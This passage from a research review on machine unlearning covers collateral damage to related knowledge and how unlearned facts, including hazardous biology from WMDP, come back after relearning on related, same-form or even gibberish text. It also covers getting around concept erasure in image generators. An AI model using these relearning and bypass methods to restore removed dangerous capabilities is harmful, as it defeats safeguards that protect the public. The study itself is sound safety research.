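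### An example with a shared direction

Unlearning pushes the weights in a direction that depends on the target, unlike random drift or uniform decay. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a push can link what happens to the target with what happens to its neighbours.

Imagine a set of medical and biological facts whose inputs all contain a common direction *u*, and that each fact also has a direction of its own, $v_i$, at right angles to everything else:

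$$x_i = \sqrt{s}\,u + \sqrt{1-s}\,v_i$$

*s* is the squared weight of the shared direction *u*, and it equals the overlap between any two facts. If unlearning moves the weights only along *u*, every fact, target or neighbour, loses the same amount of output.

An engineer notices the damage to biology and retrains the unit on *k* biological facts until their outputs are right again. Gradient descent adds the same multiple *c* of each fact's inputs to the weights. Each of the *k* facts gains *c* from its own inputs and *cs* from each of the other *k* − 1, which comes to $c\,(1+(k-1)s)$. A fact outside the retraining gains *cks*. When the retrained facts have regained everything, any other fact has therefore regained a fraction

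$$\frac{ks}{1+(k-1)s}$$

of what it lost. If *s* is 0.5, this is 50% for one relearned fact, 80% for four and 90% for nine. The medical target is one of those other facts, so repairing the damaged neighbours also brings it back. No choice of biological facts would avoid this, because the damage contained nothing specific to medicine.

The same expression gives Hinton and Plaut's 94% when *k* = 50 and *s* = 0.25. Their figure applies only to the start of retraining, because random drift leaves each item with a different error. In the shared-direction example, all the errors are equal, so the ratio holds until retraining is complete.

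Real unlearning would rarely move the weights along the shared direction alone. Gradient ascent on the target also moves them along the part of the target's inputs that no neighbour shares. Each neighbour then loses a fraction *s* of what the target loses. Relearning *k* neighbours can repair only the shared part, and the target regains a fraction $ks^2/(1+(k-1)s)$ of its loss, which never exceeds *s*. The table compares the two cases for *s* = 0.5.

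| Neighbours relearned | Target restored if unlearning moved only the shared direction | Target restored after gradient ascent on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% |

A retain set can reduce both problems in this example. Holding the outputs of nine neighbours fixed during unlearning prevents almost all movement along the shared direction, so the weights move mostly along the target's own direction. Other neighbours then lose 9% as much as the target instead of 50%, and retraining on the nine afterwards restores nothing, because their outputs never changed. A retain set of unrelated facts would not give this protection.

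The case in the middle column resembles the language model in which Palit and colleagues mostly restored lost recall by subtracting single directions. That model lost recall as a side effect of learning new facts, so deliberate unlearning may not work the same way.

### Nonmonotonic plasticity

In the linear unit, damage rises steadily with overlap. Psychologists have proposed that in human memory, the neighbours most at risk are instead those that become moderately active while a person retrieves something else.

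Norman, Newman and Detre (2007), in *A Neural Network Model of Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, built a network that can produce this pattern. Groups of units represent memories, and a general damping of activity, which they call inhibition, normally allows only the units with the strongest input to stay active. As the network practises *orange* from the cue *fruit*, the damping rises and falls in a regular cycle:

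1. At the normal level, the units for *orange* are active and those for *banana* are not.
2. When damping rises, the weakest parts of *orange* switch off. The learning rule strengthens their connections to the rest of *orange*.
3. When damping falls, strong competitors such as *banana* switch on. The learning rule weakens their connections to the other active units, including each other.

Because the units for *banana* lose some of their connections to one another, the word becomes harder to recall from *monkey* as well as from *fruit*. A rare member of the category gets too little input to switch on even when damping is low, so it is not weakened. When people only restudy *fruit–orange*, seeing the full word gives *orange* such an advantage that *banana* hardly competes. The model can therefore reproduce several findings that are hard to explain by stronger competitors alone. It also allows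 for exceptions, because the rule weakens a competitor less if it is already active before the damping falls.

*A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories* (Ritvo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) states the general version, called the nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis: a memory doesn't change if it stays inactive, loses connections if it becomes moderately active, and gains them if it becomes highly active. In the paper's model, moderate activity makes two memories share fewer units, and high activity makes them share more.

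Ritvo and colleagues tested the model against an experiment on memory for colours. People learned pairs of objects that were identical except in colour, each linked to a different face, and later tried to reproduce an object's colour on a colour wheel. When the two colours were 48 or 72 degrees apart, people were accurate. At 24 degrees they remembered the colours as more different than they were, and at 6 degrees this exaggeration disappeared. The distortion was largest at intermediate similarity, as the hypothesis predicts, but people still had the memory. The model's parameters were set by hand to match the broad pattern of results, so the fit shows that the hypothesis can explain the data but is weaker evidence that it does.

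Brain scans provide some independent support. Lewis-Peacock and Norman (2014), in *Competition between items in working memory leads to forgetting*, scanned people as they switched between thinking of two pictures. People were worse at recognizing the pictures later if their brain activity had shown close competition between the two than if it had shown a decisive switch. *Retrieval practice facilitates memory updating by enhancing and differentiating medial prefrontal cortex* reports a U-shaped relation between how active a competing memory became during retrieval practice and how active it became at the final test, measured in ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in visual recognition. Both results are correlations with naturally varying brain activity, so a lapse of attention, for example, could have affected both the competition and the later memory.

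If activity increases with overlap, the linear unit and the hypothesis disagree most about the closest neighbours:

| Neighbour of the target | Gradient ascent in a linear unit | Nonmonotonic plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No loss | No change |
| Moderately related | Small loss | Most weakening |
| Very closely related | Largest loss | Little weakening, or strengthening |

Gradient ascent and retrieval practice are also different operations. Gradient ascent lowers the output on the target, which lowers the output on its neighbours too. Retrieval practice strengthens *orange*. A linear unit that raised its output on *orange* would also raise it on *banana*, whereas in retrieval-induced forgetting, practising *orange* makes *banana* harder to recall. A model needs some form of competition between answers to explain this forgetting.

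The hypothesis predicts that the effect of deliberate suppression on the target itself depends on how fully the target comes to mind. If *roach* stays fully out of mind when *ordeal* appears, the memory shouldn't change. If it half comes to mind, it should weaken, and if it intrudes completely, it may grow stronger. This could partly explain why suppression-induced forgetting varies so much between experiments. It also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the people who most often checked whether they still remembered the suppressed words later recalled them better than baseline words. An experiment on collateral forgetting could compare the two curves directly by testing near, intermediate and distant neighbours of *roach*. Testing only near and distant ones might miss the peak that the hypothesis predicts.

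### What the linear models leave out

Stone and Jupp acknowledge that their theorems may not apply to some nonlinear networks, although a linear unit can approximate many of them. The most important difference between a linear unit and a language model is probably that the unit's inputs are fixed, whereas the language model computes its own representations, which unlearning changes. Unlearning may therefore increase or decrease the overlap between two facts, so a researcher who measures overlap only in the original model may mispredict both the damage and the recovery.

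The number of weights is also a poor guide to how much recovery to expect in a large network, because the theorem assumes random inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction. Under that assumption, $n_2/n$ implies that relearning a few hundred facts would do almost nothing for a model with a billion weights. Hinton and Plaut showed that the transfer between two random items shrinks as the number of inputs grows if inputs vary around zero, but not if they are zeros and ones, because such inputs share a positive average that acts like the shared direction *u*. Representations in a language model also share a lot, so the relevant *n* may be the number of directions that a topic uses, which could be far smaller than the number of weights.

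Memory tests usually record whether an answer is right, while a linear unit's output changes smoothly. A fact may still be the model's most probable answer after losing 40% of its support, but not after losing slightly more. A little retraining could make it the most probable answer again, so a small change in the weights could look like a sudden recovery. Hinton and Plaut raise a related problem for experiments on people. Retraining may strengthen an old memory, but the retrained answers may also come to mind first and hide the improvement. They add that with enough training, a network tends to use separate units for unrelated items, which would reduce transfer between them.

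These models explain recovery but give no reason to expect rebound. A unit that learned every item perfectly and never forgot has no error to correct, so further training on those items leaves it unchanged, and a unit that forgot and then relearned can at best match its accuracy. If a suppressed target ended up stronger than in a comparable network that never suppressed it, the cause would have to be something other than shared storage in a linear unit.

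## Experiments on damage to related knowledge in neural networks

In a linear unit, gradient ascent on a target does the most damage to the items that overlap with it most. Experiments on larger networks show a similar pattern. Standard tests often miss it because they average over a lot of knowledge that has little to do with the target.

### The ripple curve

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the damage spreads when a language model unlearns hazardous biology. For any topic *c*, they compare the original model θ with the unlearned model θ′:

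$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

*U* is the model's accuracy on questions about *c*. The ripple curve plots the average Δ over all topics at each semantic distance from the target. If the original model answers 80% of the questions at distance 10 correctly and the unlearned model answers 68%, the curve's value at that distance is 12 points.

The target is the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology in the WMDP benchmark. Rinberg and colleagues generated new questions around it in three steps:

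1. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 named the main topic of each WMDP-Bio question, which gave 584 different seed topics. A question about how anthrax toxin is produced, for example, gave *Bacillus anthracis*.
2. A search program ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each seed topic and kept the nearest 1,000. An article's rank is its distance.
3. Claude extracted five to ten facts from each article and wrote five questions about them, with four possible answers each.

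This produced 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. For the seed topic *Influenza B virus*, the ten nearest articles include *Influenza A virus*. *Rhinovirus* ranks between 50th and 100th, *Herd immunity* ranks between 250th and 500th, and the articles beyond 500th include some as remote as *Lists of films*.

Rank measures distance only roughly, so broad bands of distance are more meaningful than exact ranks. Wikipedia has so many articles about influenza that the 400th nearest may still be closely related, while the 50th nearest for an obscure topic may already be off the subject. The article ranked nearest to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album. When Rinberg and colleagues asked people which of two topics was closer to a seed topic, 85–97% of the answers agreed with the ranking if one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, but only about half agreed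 if both were far away.

### Damage by method and distance

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The original model's accuracy was high at every distance from the target. All eight unlearned versions lost accuracy close to the target. The loss generally shrank with distance, but some was still visible beyond distance 50.

| Method | What it does | Loss of accuracy |
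|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set | More than 25% at distance 1, and large at all distances |
| TAR | Trains the model to withstand later fine-tuning on the target | More than 25% at distance 1, and large at all distances |
| ELM | Trains the model to continue hazardous text as a novice would | Clear near the target, fading smoothly |
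| RMU | Moves representations of target text toward a random vector | Clear near the target, growing as unlearning continues |
| RepNoise | Makes representations of harmful text resemble random noise | Clear near the target, fading with distance |
| RMU-LAT | Adds simulated attacks on the representations to RMU | Moderate near the target, with less spread |
| RR | Makes representations of target text unrelated to the original ones | Moderate near the target, almost none far away |
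| PB&J | Removes directions linked to the target from the representations | Moderate near the target, almost none far away |

The 25% is relative to the original accuracy, so a model that had answered 80% of the questions correctly would fall below 60%. Methods that caused more forgetting near the target also tended to cause more damage at distances 50 and 500. It is therefore hard to compare the precision of two methods unless both cause the same amount of forgetting of the target.

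The damage also changed during unlearning. Across eight saved stages, accuracy fell steadily under RMU, but it fell and then partly recovered under ELM and GradDiff. Stopping at a different stage could therefore change the ranking of the methods.

Part of the loss at large distances may be damage to knowledge close to the target. The models unlearned hazardous biology as a whole, and an article that ranks 700th for one seed topic may rank fifth for another. Rinberg and colleagues count such an article at both distances, and the average question is counted at about eight distances. If they had used only each article's smallest distance, the curve would probably have fallen more steeply.

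Some of the loss on articles close to the target is intended. The article closest to *2001 anthrax attacks* is *Anthrax weaponization*, which the engineer presumably wants the model to forget too. Rinberg and colleagues therefore don't specify exactly how the loss should fall with distance from the target, though they expect it to be large nearby and small far away.

They repeated the ELM test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which come from three other model families, and found almost the same curve each time. They suggest that the curve depends on the method and not on the model. That may be true of ELM, but they repeated the RMU test only on Zephyr, and other results make the claim doubtful for RMU. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ELM, reports that RMU lowered accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test,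 by 1 point for Zephyr, 7 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 22 points for the base version of Llama 3 8B. RMU's settings may have suited Zephyr better, but a prediction based on the Zephyr result would have badly underestimated the damage to the two Llama models.

### Exact test questions and their neighbours

The second main finding of Rinberg and colleagues is that the models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about the nearest topics. They call this gap "the bomb next door". Gandikota and colleagues give an idea of how far scores on the original questions can fall. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 71% of them correctly before unlearning, 60% after RepNoise, 46% after RMU and 32% after ELM, where guessing would give 25%. (Rinberg and colleagues used unlearned models that another team had released, so their scores may differ somewhat.)

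Rinberg and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses particular wordings rather than the concepts behind them. If they are right, a low benchmark score overstates how much the model has forgotten. They also say that words with several meanings may have put some unrelated articles close to the target.

But the two sets of questions differ in more than wording. The WMDP-Bio questions often test specialist knowledge, whereas the new ones test the most important facts in an encyclopedia article. A model could lose the first kind of knowledge and keep the second even if wording had no effect on its answers. People answered the new questions about equally well at every distance, which shows that the questions don't get worse with distance, but not that they are comparable to the WMDP-Bio questions. The gap is also much smaller when the curve uses a direct measure of similarity between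 articles instead of rank. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter would have to paraphrase the WMDP-Bio questions.

### Limits of multiple-choice tests and small models

Multiple-choice tests can make damage look larger or smaller than it is. In RippleBench, the correct answer is C for 44% of the questions and D for 8%. A model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would score 44% if it always chose C and 8% if it always chose D. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance doesn't affect their comparisons, because the models being compared answer the same questions. It could still affect them if unlearning changes which letter a model prefers when unsure.

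A model can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly but write poor text. Gandikota and colleagues asked unlearned versions of Zephyr open-ended questions about the target topic, then used another model to measure the perplexity of the answers, or how improbable the text was. Normal text has low perplexity. The original model's answers scored 6, compared with 11 after unlearning with ELM and 25 after RMU, although RMU had lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only 1 point. Because the questions were about the target, the poor text is not itself collateral damage, but a multiple-choice score would not reveal a similar problem on neighbouring topics either.

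Most of the models in these experiments have seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Gandikota and colleagues also applied ELM to Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion, and its MMLU score fell by 2 points, about as much as Llama 3 8B Instruct's. That is some evidence that general damage doesn't grow with model size, but little evidence about damage to related knowledge. Single questions also can't show what happens in long tasks. A model that works through a problem in many steps might reconstruct a missing fact from related ones, or it might fail the whole task without it.

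### Image classifiers and the retrained reference

RippleBench compares the unlearned model with the original. Comparing it instead with a model retrained without the unlearned data would show which losses were unnecessary. Dolgova and Stich could train such a model because they used small image classifiers. In their first experiment, a network that recognised handwritten digits unlearned the digit 9. Compared with a network retrained without any 9s, it lost more accuracy on the digits whose representations were closer to those of 9.

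Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They deleted half the training images of couches and compared several unlearning methods with retraining. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
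| Retrained reference | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points across all retained images but by 33.1 points on retained couches. The loss on couches barely affected the average because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so only about 250 couches remained among nearly 50,000 images. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images, did even better on average but also did badly on couches.

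After gradient ascent, the network recognised 67% of the retained couches and 69% of the deleted ones. It had become worse at recognising couches in general but had not selectively forgotten the deleted images. The retrained network recognised almost all the couches it had seen and about half of the others.

How much the damage was concentrated on related images varied by method. Random labels lowered accuracy by 5 points on all retained images and 11 on retained couches, but hardly changed accuracy on new couches. Simple fine-tuning on the retained images lowered accuracy slightly more overall (5.8 points) than on retained couches (4.5). Dolgova and Stich also sorted images by their similarity to the deleted ones, and found that accuracy and confidence generally differed more from the retrained network's on more similar images.

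### Softer targets from a small teacher

Dolgova and Stich had traced the damage to unsuitable target answers. Their remedy, which they call local teacher distillation, estimates how a retrained network would classify the deleted images. It has four steps:

1. Find the retained images whose representations are closest to the average representation of the deleted images.
2. Train a much smaller network, the teacher, on these neighbours with their correct labels.
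3. Show the teacher the deleted images and record its probabilities for each class. For one couch, these might be 50% couch, 30% chair and 20% bed.
4. Fine-tune the original network on the retained images with their correct labels and on the deleted images with the teacher's probabilities.

This reduced the loss on retained couches to 2.2 points and brought accuracy on deleted couches to within 6 points of the retrained network's. It took about 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 2 for gradient ascent.

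Dolgova and Stich also tried teachers trained on randomly chosen retained images and on the most distant ones. These teachers recognised almost none of the deleted couches, and the unlearned networks recognised only 20% and 16% of them, far below the reference. But their accuracy on retained couches stayed at 98% and 96%. Continued training on the retained images was therefore the main protection for retained couches, while a good teacher mattered for the deleted ones. This fits the theorem that fine-tuning on the retain set restores correct answers on the retained examples but doesn't guarantee them on similar new ones.

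On new couches, the local teacher still left the network 6.6 points below the reference, and the two poorer teachers left it about 12 points below. Results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, so the local teacher's advantage on these images is uncertain. The method suits a forget set of similar images. Dolgova and Stich expect that a more varied set would need several teachers or a different way of choosing neighbours.

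### Closeness in language models

Two language-model studies from 2026 also found more damage to facts whose representations were closer to the target's. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) made models unlearn facts from Wikidata, a database of linked facts, and tested whether the models retained other facts about the same subjects. After unlearning, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.85 for the quarter of those other facts least similar to the targets and 0.75 for the most similar quarter.

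They don't report how the two quarters compared before unlearning, so the closer facts may have been harder from the start. On the other hand, the range of similarity was narrow, with averages of 0.48 and 0.61 on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. The difference might have been larger if the test had included closer neighbours.

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each answer changed from the original model's, which avoided the problem of different starting points. Answers changed more for retained examples closer to the forget set. Representations can move during unlearning, which makes linear models less reliable, but in this study the distance to the forget set changed by less than 2.8% for 95% of the retained examples, and their order by distance hardly changed.

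Xu and colleagues used RWKU, a benchmark in which models unlearn what they know about real people such as the novelist Stephen King. Their method, KARU, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives rewards or penalties for them. In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", KARU penalises only the word that reveals the fact. It rewards words that are part of a refusal.

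The table shows some of their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The scores for the target and its neighbours measure how much of each correct answer the model reproduced. RULE is an earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewards or penalises whole answers. PPO and GRPO are training algorithms.

| Method | Target | Neighbours | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
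| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE with PPO | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| RULE with GRPO | 32.5 | 71.9 | 63.3 |
| KARU with PPO | 23.7 | 67.7 | 63.5 |
| KARU with GRPO | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 |

NPO lowered scores on neighbouring knowledge by 15.5 points but on general knowledge, measured by MMLU, by only half a point. Someone who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that NPO did almost no collateral damage. Gradient ascent did less damage to the neighbours, but it also barely affected the target. It was the least selective method in the table because the neighbours lost nearly as much as the target.

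### What the retain set protects

The retain set largely determines which knowledge survives. Gandikota and colleagues showed this by removing parts of ELM, which gives each possible next word *w* a new probability:

$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(w)\left(\frac{P(w\mid \text{novice})}{P(w\mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

The two conditional probabilities come from the original model, one after a prompt saying that a novice is writing and the other after a prompt saying that an expert is. η sets the strength of the change. If η is 1 and a technical term has a probability of 20% in the expert's text and 5% in the novice's, its weight falls to a quarter of its original value.

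ELM lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.5% to 56.6% when training included the retain set. Training on the hazardous texts alone lowered the score to 23.6%, no better than guessing.

However, a general retain set doesn't necessarily protect neighbours. Dahal and colleagues developed NEDS, which combines NPO with training on ten facts closely related to each target. For RWKU, they instead took the retained examples from tests of general abilities. Factual accuracy and fluency on general tests hardly changed, but the neighbours' score fell from 90.7 to 57.7. They attribute this drop to close connections between the targets and their neighbours in RWKU. Another likely reason is that the retain set didn't include neighbours.

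Xu and colleagues sampled the retained examples closest to the forget set more often, instead of sampling all retained examples equally. This raised the neighbours' score from 61.6 to 67.7 with PPO and from 65.3 to 71.1 with GRPO, while the target's score changed by half a point or less. The neighbours had scored 87.6 before unlearning, so the protection was far from complete. Because only the sampling changed, this is better evidence than a correlation that training on close neighbours protects them. Holding neighbours fixed during unlearning works for the same reason in the shared-direction example.

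### Erasing concepts from image generators

The same problem can be seen in the pictures that image generators make. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits a written prompt. Gandikota and colleagues explain that engineers can erase a concept by training the model to imitate a copy that they have steered away from that concept. Engineers can also edit the weights that connect the words of the prompt to the picture. If the erased concept is one breed of dog, the most closely related concepts are other breeds.

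Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models and Where To Find Them* that erasing a concept affected only a local region of related concepts. Earlier methods usually replaced every erased concept with the same neutral one, such as an empty prompt, but choosing a replacement to suit each target preserved other concepts better. Similarly, Dolgova and Stich concluded that the damage depends on what the network learns to produce in place of the target.

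*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) tested erasure on closely related concepts, including dog breeds and bird and flower species. Existing methods often failed to preserve the neighbours of an erased concept. The paper's own method first identifies a set of neighbours and then trains the model to keep them, which improved retention by at least 12% over earlier methods.

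Erasing a concept can damage related concepts and still leave part of the target intact. Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that people could often get around an erasure by naming a more specific kind of the erased object or describing it in more detail. As with RippleBench, success on the exact target didn't guarantee success on the rest of the concept.

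### Kept knowledge that implies the target

Some damage is unavoidable because the knowledge to be kept implies the fact to be forgotten. Suppose an engineer wants a model to forget which country a company is based in, but to remember which city it is based in and which country that city belongs to. A model that can combine the two remaining facts can still work out the company's country. To prevent this, the engineer has to remove one of those facts or weaken the model's ability to combine them.

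Dahal and colleagues included chains of two or three facts like this in their tests of forgetting. But they chose the retained facts so that no chain of up to three links led from them to the target. This makes damage to those facts easier to attribute to the method. It also means the benchmark can't show how much useful knowledge a model would have to lose to forget a target completely.

A model can also forget a fact in one direction but still recall it in the other. Dahal and colleagues score forgetting from 0, when the model reproduces the whole correct answer, to 1, when it reproduces none of it. After NPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.64 on direct questions about the targets but only 0.21 on reversed ones, such as a question that gives the capital and asks for the country. With NEDS, the scores were 1.00 and 0.73.

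The scores for retained facts, where higher is better, were 0.73 before unlearning, 0.70 after NEDS and 0.94 after NPO. NPO had no obvious way to teach the model those facts, so the increase probably reflects a change in how the model phrased its answers. A score based on matching words can therefore hide a loss of knowledge or suggest a gain that didn't occur.

Avoidable damage is harder to separate from unavoidable damage when the topic is broad, like hazardous biology. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model may be able to rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge. Removing the capability might then require removing some of that knowledge, along with other abilities that depend on it. A retrained reference model would help to separate the two kinds of damage.

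If a company left all cyberattack material out of a model's training data and the model still did well on a hacking test, the result would show how much skill can come from the rest of the data, as a retrained reference does. This would be filtering rather than unlearning, because the model would never have learned from the excluded material.

If most of that skill came from ordinary programming and general reasoning, an unlearning method could push the score much lower only by damaging those abilities or by stopping the model from using them for attacks. In that case, a model that scored close to zero after unlearning hacking would differ greatly from one that had never seen the cyberattack material.

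## Experiments on the return of unlearned knowledge in neural networks

Further training can help show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it. If training on some material brings back facts that the material doesn't contain, those facts must still have been stored in the model in some form. Recovery after training on the lost facts themselves is much weaker evidence, because the model may have learned them again.

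### Relearning some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this principle. They define removal by asking whether the weights still depend on the right answer. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be the same, apart from chance, as if the true year had been 1949. In symbols,

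$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where *Y* is the right answer, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* measures how much an observer could learn about one from the other.

Nobody can compute how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They divided the facts to forget into five groups of 157. They made a model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so relearning four groups should not help a model work out the fifth.

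The experiments used three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after relearning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts from the model's main training, this rate was at least 88% for every method that kept the loss of retained accuracy within 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, relearning brought back much of the accuracy on historical dates.

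The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four answers gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 80%, the unlearned model would recover to 70.4%. It would then have 45.4 of the original's 55 points above guessing, or about 83%.

Deeb and Roger supported the test with two controls, both using invented people whose random birth years were taught by fine-tuning. In the first, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31% on the fifth group after training on the other four, so practice with this kind of question hardly helped. In the second, they ensured that the facts would survive unlearning by storing them in layers that unlearning could not change. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy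 on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, and retraining the model on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

When Deeb and Roger unlearned the birthdays in the ordinary way, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the main training does, which makes them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more durable than it is for the knowledge that engineers usually want to remove. But they tried only one set of invented facts. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because relearning some might not uncover the others if the network still stores each in a different place.

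The design is similar to Hinton and Plaut's and to that of the scrambled-keyboard experiments with people. The model that never saw the birthdays is the control, because it can improve only by guessing or practice.

### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether training on merely related text can restore unlearned material. In one experiment, a model unlearned the Harry Potter books and then trained on excerpts that never mention Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning, but "Hermione Granger" again after the extra training. In another experiment, a model unlearned TOFU's invented authors and then relearned facts that left out one book by each author.

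In both cases, the missing name returned more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. In the TOFU experiment, success declined after about 40 steps of relearning.

Hu and colleagues found a similar return of hazardous knowledge after training on public background material that did not answer any of the test questions. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9 before unlearning, 1.7 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 5.2 after relearning. The unlearned model had been writing garbled text, so part of the gain may come from writing coherently again. This makes the result weaker evidence than the return of a missing character's name, which fluency alone can't supply.

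A simpler experiment varied how closely the relearned and missing items were connected. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorize lists of first names in which *Anthony* was sometimes followed by *Mark*. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the lists, cut off after *Anthony*. *Mark* returned in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 97% of tests if it had occurred five times, in 23% if three times, and in none if once. As in a linear unit, relearning one item restored the other more when the two were more strongly associated.

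They also tried other relearning texts:

| Relearning text | Tests in which *Mark* returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in *Anthony* | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in *Anthony* | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

The 9% for gibberish resembles Harvey and Stone's finding that training on unrelated pairs can briefly improve performance on old ones. Almost any change to the weights may disturb the suppression a little.

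### Shared topic or shared sentence form

The row for Japanese text is a hint that form matters, since text containing the right name in an unfamiliar setting did no better than gibberish. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence form drives recovery more than topic does.

Yoon and colleagues first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark on which models had recovered more after training on text closer to the forgotten topic. The closer texts were often longer, so the models took more training steps on them. BLUR also measured recovery at a fixed point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When they gave every text the same number of steps and used the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, *Lorem ipsum* filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. These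 scores measure how closely the wording matches the original model's answers, so some of the apparent recovery may be the return of common phrases.

Their main experiment avoids that problem by counting only exact full names. Llama 2 7B unlearned ten TOFU authors. The researchers then trained it on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it could name the authors again. They scored similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other:

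$$\text{similarity} = 1-\frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

| Questions | Example | Similarity to the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Test | What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956? | |
| Same authors, different form | In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | 0.23 |
| Different authors, same form | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei on 05/11/1991? | 0.45 |

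Under all three unlearning methods tested, relearning from questions with the same form as the unlearned ones restored more names than relearning from questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored none of the names, however long the relearning lasted. Questions about other authors restored the names within a few steps, although those questions never mentioned them.

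However, the two sets also differ in direction. The questions about the same authors give the name and ask for the birthplace, while the test gives the birthplace and asks for the name, and a model can answer correctly in one direction but not the other. A fairer comparison would include questions about the same authors that also ask for the name but are worded differently from the test.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating the standard phrases in an answer ("The full name of the author is …") from the name itself. During unlearning, the loss rose more on the phrases than on the names. In their account, relearning the form of the answer makes the phrases probable again, and the model then produces the name. If this is right, varying the wording of the forget set should make the model forget the name itself. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions before unlearning, and after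 50 steps of gradient ascent the names did not return.

Paraphrasing also reduced the collateral damage, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. An average of three scores on the authors the model was meant to remember rose from 0.16 to 0.31. Even with paraphrasing, the model gave the correct answers about those authors a probability of only 0.06, so the collateral damage was still large.

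The multiple-choice format shared by the relearning and test questions may also have contributed to Deeb and Roger's results. But their models had unlearned the facts as plain text, so relearning did not simply restore the phrases that unlearning had suppressed.

Relearning does not always bring back unlearned knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of relearning on the TOFU benchmark. Training on indirect text recovered little of the knowledge, as did training on text from only one source, while training on a mixture of forget and retain examples recovered the most.

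### Directions that relearning restores

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem, within the network's representations, with features that many examples share, such as sentence form. They collected Llama 3.1 8B's representations of the forget set and ranked the directions in them by how much the examples varied along each. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the representations mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions were smaller but lasted better.

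In their simplified model of training, the fraction of the change that relearning reverses along direction *k* is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

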